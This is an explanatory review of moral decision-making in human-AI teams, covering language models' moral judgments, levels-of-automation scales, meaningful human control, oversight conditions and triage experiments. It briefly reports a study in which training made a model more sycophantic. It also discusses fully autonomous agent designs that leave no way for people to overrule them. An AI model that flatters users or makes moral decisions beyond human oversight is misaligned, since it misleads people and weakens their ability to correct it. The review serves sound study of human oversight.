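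*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) concludes that training can make a model's moral verdicts more consistent without improving its moral judgment. The researchers rewarded a model for moral arguments that the model itself judged to be good, and its verdicts became more consistent when the order of presentation changed. Two variants of the training gave similar gains in consistency but made the model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

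Models also represent some people's values better than others'. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models matched people's judgments only where people largely agreed, and they drew on a narrower set of values. Sampling from profiles of human values improved the match by 64%. More capable models won't necessarily do better. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that they differed more from a nationally representative sample of people than less capable models did.

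*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' advice on personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the surveyed values. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at more than twice the average. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the surveyed values, because the models relied on traditional stereotypes that recent surveys don't support. Naming the country changed all three models' advice. Writing in the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and had no effect on GPT-5.4's.

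Training data may explain some of this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, an earlier model trained on 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly from educated workers in the United States. A hospital elsewhere could add its own patients' values, but it would first have to find out what they are.

### Which requirements do language models meet?

| Requirement | State of the evidence |
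|---|---|
| People express their values adequately | Partly met. Models accept values in ordinary words, but people's answers to hard cases vary |
| The agent incorporates those values faithfully | Partly met. Prompts and training on human decisions help, but models may agree with people for different reasons |
| The agent recognises moral decisions in time | Not reliably met. Models often pass over moral issues that their instructions don't mention |
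| The agent understands the implications | Largely met for written dilemmas that already contain the relevant facts |
| People know when to ask again | Not met. Changed choices don't reveal whether values have changed |

Letting the agent make the moral decision is no longer impossible. A developer could connect a 2026 model to the triage simulation and let it assign every bed, and the model could probably produce better explanations of its choices than the scoring rule could. It is harder to show that those choices follow the values of the people the model is supposed to represent.

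A hospital could test this by giving the agent and its doctors the same unfamiliar cases. It should expect some disagreement. If a doctor departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, an agent that always gave that usual answer would disagree with the doctor in 20% of cases. A much higher rate would suggest that the agent had learned the wrong values. The hospital should also check which patients are worse off when they disagree, because the overall rate could be low even if the agent sends nearly every patient like the bus driver to the ward.

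## How team designs map onto levels of automation

Team designs range from a surgeon who makes every moral decision to a robot that makes them all. Engineers have long divided this range into numbered levels of automation, each describing how much of a task, or of one stage of it, the machine does without the person. If these levels capture what matters about a team design, a hospital or a navy could use them to specify briefly what a robot may do alone.

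### Three scales

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Its ten levels could also describe a surgical robot. At level 1, the surgeon gets no help. At levels 2 to 4, the robot offers every option, a few of them, or only one. At level 5, it makes the repair if the surgeon approves, and at level 6 it makes the repair unless the surgeon vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9, it acts first, then informs the surgeon always, only if asked, or only if it decides to. At level 10, it acts and ignores the surgeon.

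The lower levels of automation mostly concern who comes up with the options, and the higher ones who authorises the action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates these questions by giving each of four stages its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For example, a hospital could fully automate diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

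NASA engineers made a similar division in 2003, while designing flight management software for a future crewed spacecraft. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, Proud, Hart and Mrozinski complain that designers usually asked whose system was smarter instead of how autonomous each function should be. A computer may be the safer choice for a split-second decision, but automating a function makes little sense if the crew won't trust it or the cost outweighs the benefit.

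Proud and colleagues took their four stages (observe, orient, decide and act) from military strategist John Boyd's "OODA loop". Each stage has eight levels, from a person working alone to a computer that shows the person nothing. They warn that the same level can have different costs and training requirements at different stages, as a 5 for acting does compared with a 5 for orienting.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. Approval before action is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale but level 3 on NASA's. Level 4 means a single suggestion on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and a timed veto on NASA's, so a contract that asked for a "level 4 robot" without naming the scale could lead to a serious misunderstanding.

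### Eight levels with names

Van Tuijn and colleagues adapted the NASA scale for people who work with uncrewed vehicles. They gave each level a name and a loop status:

| Level | Name | How the work is divided | Loop status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | The person does everything without automation | The person "is the loop" |
| 2 | Operated | The person does every step, using the machine as a tool and backup | In |
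| 3 | Informed | The person creates and assigns tasks, and the machine carries them out under strict supervision | In |
| 4 | Task delegation | The machine proposes tasks and the person selects one, but the machine proceeds with its own proposal if time runs out | In |
| 5 | Play delegation | The person sets goals and constraints. The machine selects a prepared plan (a "play"), and the person has some time to veto it | On |
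| 6 | Goal delegation | The person sets goals. The machine generates tasks, starts the best one and informs the person, who can then intervene | On |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | The person sets the mission, hears from the machine only when the context requires it, and can override a decision once the machine has begun to carry it out | On |
| 8 | Mission delegation | The person sets the mission, then gets no updates and cannot intervene | Out |

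The names are an improvement, since "goal delegation" is easier to discuss than "level 6". The loop labels are less reliable. Level 4 counts as in the loop and level 5 as on the loop, but at both levels the machine will act if the person does nothing within a time limit. For the acting stage, the only difference between the two levels on NASA's original scale is whether designers fix the time limit in advance or let it depend on the context.

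The original scale also offers a way to resolve the contradiction in the naval design, where a countdown can replace approval. At level 3 of NASA's scale, the machine acts only after a human approves. At level 4, it acts unless a human vetoes the action in time. Van Tuijn and colleagues require approval for critical actions but call this a "Level 4 veto", which merges the two levels. If they moved critical actions to level 3, the operator's silence would no longer count as approval, and the rest of the design could stay unchanged.

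### The naval test

Van Tuijn and colleagues tested two fixed designs for their uncrewed boats, one at level 4 and one at level 6. At level 4, the operator chose between proposed tasks, and at level 6, the operator set goals and the system did the rest. The first pair of experts assessed both designs in a scenario with three steps, from low urgency to an acute threat, and preferred neither design for the whole scenario.

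The mixed design that followed combines the levels by stage:

- **Observe:** the system gathers and filters detections at level 6, and the operator can call up detailed data.
- **Orient:** the system labels what it has detected and gives its reasons, also at level 6, but the operator can check the unfiltered view.
- **Decide:** the system ranks possible actions at level 4, and the operator can overrule the ranking or add an action.
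- **Act:** the system carries out routine manoeuvres at level 6 and critical ones at level 4.

Van Tuijn and colleagues conclude from the experts' assessments that the preferred level of automation depends on the stage and the context. They also write that the evaluation "confirmed" that mixed patterns best reflect operational, regulatory and technological realities.

Four experts are too few to confirm these conclusions. Even if half of all naval experts disagreed with a conclusion, four chosen at random would all agree with it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and two would both agree 25% of the time. The first two experts assessed the fixed designs and the other two assessed the mixed one, so apparently no expert compared all three. The test collected opinions about interfaces and didn't measure whether operators made better decisions. Its results give a navy reason to develop the mixed design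 further, but not yet to rely on it.

The mixed design has a weakness that matters especially for moral decisions. Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that a high level of automation in the early stages can lead to over-reliance or late intervention. If the system wrongly labels a fishing boat as a threat at level 6, the operator at level 4 will be choosing between responses to a threat. The operator can check the unfiltered view, but there may not be time to do so when a threat is acute.

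### Where the four moral patterns fall

Each pattern from van der Waa and colleagues needs two entries, one for routine work and one for moral decisions, because it treats them differently. The patterns don't include positions on the eight-level scale, so the placements below are an interpretation.

| Pattern | Routine work | Moral decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | 6 (on the loop) | 1 (the person is the loop) |
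| Supported | 6 or 7 (on the loop) | 2 (in the loop) |
| Coactive | 8 (out of the loop) until the agent calls | 3 or 4 (in the loop) |
| Autonomous | 8 (out of the loop) | 8 (out of the loop) |

In the human moral decision maker pattern, the robot carries out routine steps without asking, while the surgeon watches and can stop a step that has begun. This fits level 6, since level 5 would require the robot to announce each step and give the surgeon time to veto it. Moral decisions are at level 1 because the robot contributes nothing to them.

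In the supported pattern, the surgeon can still halt the robot but no longer has to monitor the task. Routine work is at level 6 if the robot reports everything it does, and at level 7 if it reports only what the context requires. The moral decision is at level 2, because the surgeon makes the choice and uses the robot's explanation as a tool. But if the surgeon relies on the robot to predict the patient's later quality of life, the orient stage is closer to level 3, where the computer is the main source of analysis.

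Routine work in the coactive pattern belongs at level 8 because the surgeon sees none of it and cannot intervene until the robot calls, whereas level 7 would allow an override. The moral decision is harder to place. On NASA's scale, the person and the computer both rank the options at levels 3 and 4, but the person's ranking takes precedence at level 3 and the computer's at level 4. The coactive pattern requires the two to decide together but does not specify whose view prevails. It also has no countdown, so level 4 fits only in part. If the robot removes options before the surgeon sees them, the decide stage resembles level 6, where the person gets a reduced list.

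The autonomous pattern is at level 8 throughout. The values people state beforehand serve as the mission goal, and the pattern includes no way for anyone to interrupt. If a hospital added a display and a stop button, both entries would fall to 6 or 7, but the robot would still make the moral decisions.

A single automation level for the whole robot would hide most of the difference between these team designs. Suppose an operation involves 200 decisions, two of them moral. In the human moral decision maker pattern, the surgeon makes the two moral decisions at level 1 and the robot makes the other 198 at level 6, so the average level is (198 × 6 + 2 × 1) / 200 = 5.95. If the robot also made the moral decisions at level 6, the surgeon would lose the initiative in both, but the average would rise only to 6. Averaging levels also makes little sense because they are only ranks, like places in a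 race.

### What a level leaves out

Two hypothetical surgical robots make the repair only after the surgeon approves it, which is level 3 for acting. Robot A displays only "Confirm repair?" The surgeon has to notice that the repair conflicts with the patient's wish, and only the surgeon can change which actions need approval. Robot B detects the conflict, displays the wish and explains what each option would mean for the patient, but it also selects which repairs to ask about. A surgeon who had forgotten the wish would be more likely to hesitate with Robot B, but with Robot A the surgeon at least knows that every repair will come up for approval.

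The level of automation alone doesn't distinguish these robots. NASA's separate stages help a little, since gathering and interpreting information have their own levels. But a robot could be highly automated at filtering and interpreting every sign of bleeding and still have no category for a patient's wishes.

The mapping table's column for moral decisions applies only once someone recognises the repair as a moral decision. Until then, the robot treats it as routine work. If the surgeon misses a moral decision in the human moral decision maker pattern, it is therefore handled at level 6 instead of level 1. If the robot misses one in the coactive pattern, it is handled at level 8 instead of level 3 or 4.

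Explanation is a small part of NASA's scale. At levels 5 and 6 for deciding, the computer shows why it ranked the options as it did, but at level 7 it does not. The explanation covers only the machine's reasoning, not the moral context.

The scales also don't specify who may change the level. The National Academies distinguish adaptive automation, where the system sets the level, from adaptable automation, where the operator does. The human moral decision maker and supported patterns are adaptable because the person starts the switch to a moral decision. The coactive pattern is adaptive. The firefighting robots of Verhagen and colleagues combined the two, because the robots allocated decisions and people could reallocate them.

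According to a 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun, which the National Academies cite, few studies have compared adaptable automation, where the person changes the level of automation, with adaptive automation, where the machine does. Those studies have generally found that adaptable automation is better for workload and performance and that people prefer it. People can prepare for a change they make themselves, but they may be too busy to make it, as is likely for a surgeon dealing with a sudden complication. A cautious rule would let either the surgeon or the robot pass a decision to the surgeon, but let only the surgeon pass one to the robot, though this would cause some needless alarms.

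### The dispute over levels

Some researchers think levels are the wrong starting point. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) includes among its myths the ideas that autonomy has clearly separated levels and that machines are simple substitutes for people. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object that most approaches to human-machine cooperation, including dynamic task allocation, use levels as the criterion for dividing tasks.

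Their alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence, meaning what each team member needs from the others. It is a general design method, distinct from the coactive moral pattern. A designer would first ask what the surgeon must be able to observe, predict and direct in the robot's work, and then how much the robot should do alone. In the repair case, a designer who asked these questions would quickly come to the patient's wish, while one who chose a level of automation might not.

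The critics also helped develop the team design patterns. Matthew Johnson later co-created the pattern language, and Catholijn Jonker, another co-author of *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, helped write the 2020 moral patterns. Van Tuijn and colleagues now use levels of automation to construct such patterns, so the two approaches can be combined in practice.

Mica Endsley and David Kaber are the best-known defenders of levels of automation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they explored intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved. According to the National Academies' summary, they reply to critics that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, let researchers study systematically how automation affects people, can change during the work, and concern choices that designers have to make anyway.

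The last point is hard to dispute, because somebody must decide whether the robot asks before making the repair. The third point addresses the complaint that levels make the division of labour permanent. None of the four fully addresses the objection about interdependence, since a rule that the robot must ask doesn't give the surgeon what they need to answer well.

Industry's experience with levels of automation is mixed. Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that several airlines first trained pilots with rigid definitions of levels and later abandoned them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, which don't fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

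Kaber counts carmakers' adoption of a scale for automated driving as evidence that levels are useful. But Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2016 version of the scale excludes automatic emergency braking. A car's level therefore doesn't show whether it will brake for a pedestrian, much as a surgical robot's level doesn't show whether it will mention the patient's wish.

Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023), in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*, propose using both levels of automation and coactive design. They expect levels to suit simple, stable settings, where people can plan who does what, and coactive design to suit complex, changing ones, where the team has to keep adjusting. They then drew on workshops with military officers to assess a mission in which fighter aircraft work with drones.

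The results only partly fit this theory. In complex settings, Stensrud and colleagues rated coordination "high" with levels of automation and only "medium" with coactive design, although coactive design had the lower cost. They call these ratings preliminary. A hospital could still combine the approaches, using fixed levels for suturing and a more interactive arrangement for complications.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about why people lose track of automated work. Researchers who study levels of automation have mostly looked for the cause in how much the machine does. Johnson and Bradshaw, whom Stensrud and colleagues cite, blame systems whose workings people can't see. If they are right, a surgeon could stay well informed about a highly automated robot as long as its work was visible and predictable.

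### Better until it fails

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that the amount of automation matters. The lumberjack effect is named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

Their main evidence is a meta-analysis that three of them published with a colleague in 2014. It covered 18 experiments that used different measures, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by amount of automation and by outcome. They then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

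| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show how consistently the outcomes rose or fell with automation, but not by how much. The results for awareness were also mixed. It fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no effect in four, and rose in two.

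The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In six experiments that covered this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a failure, so the second figure is based on little data.

For moral decisions, the same line falls roughly between a robot that explains the patient's situation and one that recommends what to do. If the finding applies here, surgeons who were used to recommendations would cope worse when the robot failed to give one. But the experiments involved tasks such as process control and air traffic control. A surgeon would notice a missing recommendation but may not recognize a bad moral recommendation as a failure.

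Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the effect holds for experts doing complex work. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In the other four, routine performance improved with more automation in one, got worse in another and showed no relation to it in two.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) examined licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator, where a computer system guided them through procedures with varying amounts of automation. They report that situation awareness rose with more automation, but the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

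Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this study never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and it isn't surprising that working automation doesn't harm people's response to a broken valve. They add that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what those readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings pointed towards the lumberjack effect.

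The objection about the valve is convincing, and it applies to surgery. More automation may help a surgeon deal with a complication, which is a failure in the patient, but if the robot overlooks the patient's wish, the automation itself has failed and the surgeon has to catch the error without its help. The objection doesn't make up for the shortage of experts in the older experiments, though, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces.

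Later research in simulated air traffic control looked at what helps people catch such failures. Its 192 participants had automation that highlighted possible collisions, automation that resolved them, or both. When only the resolving part failed, people who also had reliable highlighting noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people with no highlighting and missed the failure 8 percentage points less often. When both parts failed, people who had both missed the failure 15 points more often than people with no highlighting. People who had only highlighting did worst when it failed, missing the collision 42 points more often than people with no highlighting.

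A surgical robot that flags moral problems and also decides about them could have similar effects. Reliable flags would help the surgeon catch a bad decision, but if the robot missed a problem, a surgeon who depended on the flags could be worse off than one who never had them.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that generative AI automates all four stages at once, for untrained users and in any subject. The older findings come from people trained for a limited task, though many were students with only a few hours of practice. Pak and colleagues therefore leave open whether the lumberjack effect becomes stronger, weaker or different in kind with generative AI.

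A doctor who asks a chatbot about the repair may get the relevant facts, an interpretation and a recommendation in a single answer. The doctor still performs the operation, so the acting stage remains at level 1 or 2. The other three stages have become more automated, although nobody at the hospital chose a level for them.

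## Whether the person is in control and responsible

A doctor might ask a chatbot about the repair and then perform the operation themselves. If the chatbot left out the patient's wish, the doctor may not have known that there was a moral decision to make. It would be odd to say that this doctor controlled the decision just because they performed the operation, and perhaps unfair to blame them for it.

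### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an influential definition of such control, based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for everyday actions. In that theory, the process that leads to an action must be able to respond to good reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone under the influence of a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, so they apply both requirements to people and machines together.

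Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or facts did. Good results are therefore not enough. One image classifier told wolves from huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A surgical robot that left the complication alone because the patient was over 80 would have the same fault, even if this patient happened not to want the repair. It would also have refused the repair to a patient of the same age who wanted it.

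The tracing condition is that at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and that same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Suppose a robot's engineers know that it often misreads patients' wishes but assume that surgeons will check, while the surgeons accept responsibility but think the robot reads the wishes perfectly. Then nobody meets the condition, even if they are all conscientious.

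Tracing can lead back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. In the same way, a surgeon and patient who make a decision before an operation can control the robot that later carries it out. Someone in the room may have less control than they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a person who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on.

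Their account allows machines considerable autonomy. Van Diggelen and colleagues are stricter. They hold that under meaningful human control, people make all the moral decisions and machines may only carry them out. A robot that weighed the patient's welfare against the patient's wish would fail their test, even if it did so exactly as the surgeon would have wanted.

### Does tracing settle responsibility by itself?

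Tracking seems to add little once tracing has identified someone who understood the robot and accepted responsibility. Suppose a hospital director knows that a robot takes no account of patients' wishes and buys it anyway to save money. When the robot ignores a patient's wish, the director is plainly to blame, even though the robot did not respond to the patient's reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a military version, in which a commander deliberately uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They hold that the weapon still satisfies the tracking condition, because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. They accept that meaningful control is therefore compatible with terrible behaviour.

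Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" is ambiguous here. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and it may rest on a mistake. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because they wrongly expect rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility it is based on do. Manipulated people act on their own beliefs and desires, but these no longer respond to normative reasons. On this reading, the director's robot seems to fail tracking, yet the director is still to blame.

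Veluwenkamp adds that tracking can help assign responsibility only if different people have different normative reasons. Many consequentialists deny that they do, since they think everyone has the same reason to bring about the best outcome. If they are right, a robot that responds to the surgeon's reasons responds equally to everyone's, so tracking can't show that the surgeon in particular is responsible.

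It seems better to use the two conditions for different purposes. Tracing helps establish who should answer for an outcome. Tracking concerns whether the patient's wish could have affected the outcome, which matters to the patient whoever is blamed. Engineers may also find tracing easier to measure. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) asked a focus group of five experts how to measure control. The group favoured measuring traceability, partly through people's situation awareness and performance.

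### A stop button and four seconds

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a particular overseer must meet to reduce risks. The overseer must be able to make a relevant difference (causal power), know enough about the situation and the options (epistemic access), be able to choose an action and follow through (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The first three make the overseer morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

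Suppose the surgical robot finds the complication and announces that it will start the repair in four seconds unless the surgeon presses stop. The surgeon is watching, the button works and the robot can halt safely, but the screen doesn't show the patient's wish. Sterz and colleagues describe a simpler emergency, in which a supervisor slams the stop button just before a factory robot injures a worker. The two cases compare like this:

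| Condition | Factory robot about to injure a worker | Surgical robot about to make the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Yes | Yes, if the surgeon reacts in time |
| Epistemic access | Yes, the danger and the remedy are obvious | No, unless the surgeon already remembers the wish |
| Self-control | Yes, even a reflex can count as a decision | Yes, if the surgeon is still alert |
| Fitting intentions | Yes | Yes |
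| Tracking | Yes, the supervisor would not have pressed the button if nobody had been in danger | No, the surgeon would react in the same way whatever the patient wanted |
| Tracing | Probably to the supervisor | Probably to whoever chose the four seconds |

In the invented time budget for the bleeding vessel, a watching surgeon had 3 seconds to notice and 1 second to stop the robot, which left no time for thinking. The surgeon can therefore control whether the robot pauses, but not yet whether the patient gets the repair. If halting is safe, the surgeon can press stop within the four seconds every time and then find out what the patient wanted, but this means a halt before every repair. If halting is harmful, the surgeon has to make the moral decision in those four seconds and can do little better than guess.

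The surgeon may also have had a duty before the operation began. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that pilots who rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand, personally or through others, that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check reasonably easy. Similarly, the surgeon shares the responsibility if they knew about the four-second countdown and could have refused to work with it, but not if they discovered it during the operation.

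Some apparent powers are what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or a complaint that nobody reads. Others work, but an overseer who has to write a report after every override may stop overriding when the reasons are hard to put into words. Conflicting roles can also discourage intervention. A surgeon who has to keep the operating theatre on schedule has a motive not to press stop.

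*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) combines the four conditions with research on what makes work satisfying. It accepts that designers cannot prevent bad intentions, but argues that a more motivating job could make good intentions more likely. That would do little for the surgeon with four seconds, who lacked time rather than good intentions. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that involving a person does not guarantee effective control, particularly over systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

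### Too little responsibility, and too much blame

If the robot makes the unwanted repair and nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, there is a responsibility gap. According to Veluwenkamp, Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that such gaps are a reason for armies not to use autonomous weapons, because humanitarian law requires that someone can justly be held responsible for deaths in war. Other philosophers deny that these gaps exist, or that they are bad in themselves.

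Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin propose treating the drivers of self-driving cars as collectively responsible, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. Insurance would compensate a patient for the unwanted repair, but it would not show who had decided to ignore their wish.

Madeleine Clare Elish described the reverse problem, which she called the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person near the machine absorbs the blame for a failure they could not have prevented, which protects the system and those who built it. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver has too little time and awareness of the situation to intervene, but is blamed for a design fault.

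Both problems can arise from one accident. If nobody at the hospital or the manufacturer understood how a four-second countdown would affect moral decisions, then perhaps nobody is fully responsible for the repair. Yet the surgeon is easy to blame for having been next to the button. Blaming the surgeon would make the responsibility gap less visible without closing it, and would leave the next surgeon with the same four-second countdown.

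*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a person's responsibility should match both their ability and their authority to control the system. The surgeon had the authority to stop the repair but little ability to judge it. Whoever set the countdown probably had more of both.

People do not reliably notice when they are in a crumple zone. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, an AI system limited them to six, four, two or one possible actions, and they had up to seven seconds to choose. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people with one option felt less responsible than the others, but people with two options did not differ significantly from people with six in how responsible they felt.

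Nobody could have prevented that last crash, but people who had a choice still felt more responsible than people who had none. They may not have realised that all their options would fail. A manufacturer could exploit this by giving surgeons a second option that makes no difference, the kind of "pseudo-choice" that *Don't blame me* warns against. The experiment also offers little support for a compromise between safety and choice. Reducing six options to four or two made no significant difference to accuracy, and people chose more accurately only when the system left them a single option.

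### Seven professionals and three designs

The 2021 triage study by van der Waa and colleagues examined how seven health professionals experienced control and responsibility. Three came from hospitals, and four had experience of triage as volunteers. Working alone, each first assigned care to 16 patients, with too few beds for everyone. They then worked with three designs of an agent, with 16 patients in each round, thinking aloud as they went, and gave interviews afterwards.

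| Design | What the agent did | Sense of control | Sense of responsibility | Use of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommended care and showed survival chances | High | High, averaging 4.58 out of 5 | Little, for lack of time |
| Dynamic allocation | Kept ordinary cases and gave moral ones to the professional, who could change the allocation | Some, mainly because they could overrule the allocation | Slightly lower, averaging 4.16 | Occasional |
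| Supervised autonomy | Assigned every patient by a rule based on the professional's stated values, with no way to overrule it | None | Lowest | Mixed, but watching the agent taught them more |

Five of the six professionals who tried dynamic allocation (a technical fault excluded the seventh) found it difficult to keep an overview, although the design was meant to free them for the hard cases. The agent's patients took up beds that their own patients might need, so they felt they had to watch all the patients. Four professionals also lacked an overview under supervised autonomy and blamed the fast pace.

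Stating their values beforehand did not make any of the professionals feel in control, even when they thought the agent was following those values. In supervised autonomy, they did not feel responsible for the agent's decisions either. This is a problem for the tracing condition, because the professionals were natural people to answer for a rule they had shaped, but they didn't see themselves that way. A hospital that relied on prior instructions would have to make clear to its doctors what they were taking responsibility for.

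The professionals valued the explanations afterwards but seldom read them during the task. Two left patients with the agent because reviewing its reasons took too long. In the autonomous round, one said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." People most often wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the agent. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that too much trust in the agent also kept people from reading the explanations. That would be a serious flaw, because the explanations were partly meant to correct such trust.

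Advice was the favourite design, though the paper is inconsistent about whether three, five or all seven of the professionals put it first. Six of them liked supervised autonomy least, and the seventh wanted it only with a way to overrule the agent.

The order of the rounds makes these results harder to interpret. Everyone worked alone first, then with advice, then with dynamic allocation, and finally with the autonomous agent, so participants became more practiced and more tired as the agent's autonomy increased. A professional who felt detached in the last round may have been reacting to the design, to an hour or more of simulated triage, or both. The fall in average responsibility from 4.58 to 4.16 is also equivalent to only two or three one-point changes among six people. The interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong in these designs, such as losing track of the beds, but not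 of how often it would happen.

### Measuring three kinds of control

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tested similar designs in an experiment with 21 people who had no medical background. Participants again worked alone first, but each then used the three designs in random order, which removes the main weakness of the interview study. They had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for each group of 16 patients.

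The researchers divided meaningful human control into subjective control (feeling in control), normative control (making the team follow official guidelines) and moral control (making it follow one's own values). The paper gives effect sizes only for how believable participants found the designs. They found the autonomous agent less believable than the advising agent (0.41) and than dividing the patients with an agent (0.32). For control, its published test results allow a calculation:

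| Kind of control | Measure | Result | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Ratings of control after each round | No significant difference | W = 0.11 |
| Subjective | Contentment with four decisions shown again afterwards | No significant difference | W = 0.06 |
| Normative | Share of decisions that a medical expert had judged to fit the guidelines | Best when people and agents divided the patients, then with advice | Partial η² = 0.48 |
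| Moral | Match with the participant's stated views on age, gender, marital status and profession | No significant difference | Averages between −0.22 and 0.12, on a scale from −1 to +1 |

W runs from 0, when participants' ratings show no shared ranking of the conditions, to 1, when everyone ranks them the same way. Partial η² is the share of the variation that the design accounts for, after setting aside overall differences between participants, and 0.48 is large. According to the abstract, participants could exercise more control when they received advice or divided the work, but this is true only of the guidelines, not of how much control they felt they had.

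Even the clear result is weaker evidence of control than it seems, because when the agent decided alone, the share of decisions that fitted the guidelines depended on its scoring rule. A better rule could have made that share the highest in the table without giving the participant any more control. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that a team can follow the guidelines by coincidence and call adherence a weak measure. Adherence shows what the team did, but not whether it tracked the person's reasons and would have acted differently if those reasons had been different.

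The measure can also penalise good judgement. The expert judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were free. If a participant sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep the last intensive care bed for someone in greater danger, the measure could count this as a violation, although it might save a life. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that some participants did this, but cannot tell from their data who did. Overall, only 54% of decisions fitted the guidelines, and nobody could have reached 100% with so few beds.

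Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that the measure of moral control failed. They blame the few direct questions they used to find out what people valued. The scoring may be at fault too. If a participant favoured married patients, sending one home counted as going against the participant's values, even if that patient was barely ill. A participant who sensibly decided by symptoms would therefore score about zero, as could someone with no control at all.

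### Feeling in control and being in control

Participants across the studies disliked leaving everything to the agent. Felt control fell sharply under supervised autonomy in the interviews but did not differ significantly between designs in the experiment. The fixed order may have exaggerated the effect in the interviews. The experiment may have missed a real effect, since it had few participants and at least one ambiguous question, about whether "my decisions" had produced a good distribution of care. Participants may have answered it only for the patients they had personally assigned.

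The professionals' experience with advice is the best reason not to treat feeling in control as proof of control. In that design they made every decision, felt responsible for it and reported complete control, but many gave way to advice that they wrongly took for the judgement of other doctors. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power but lacked some of the epistemic access they needed, because they were mistaken about what was influencing them.

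The results for dynamic allocation suggest that the reverse can also happen, with a person feeling harassed while the team does well. The professionals struggled to keep an overview in that design, yet in the experiment it produced the decisions that best fitted the guidelines. The comparison is only suggestive, because the participants and procedures differed.

A sense of control still matters because it helps keep people involved. Someone who feels overwhelmed may stop trying to exercise control, as four of the professionals did when the pace discouraged them from supervising the autonomous agent. But to find out whether its surgeons can correct the robot, a hospital has to test whether they do.

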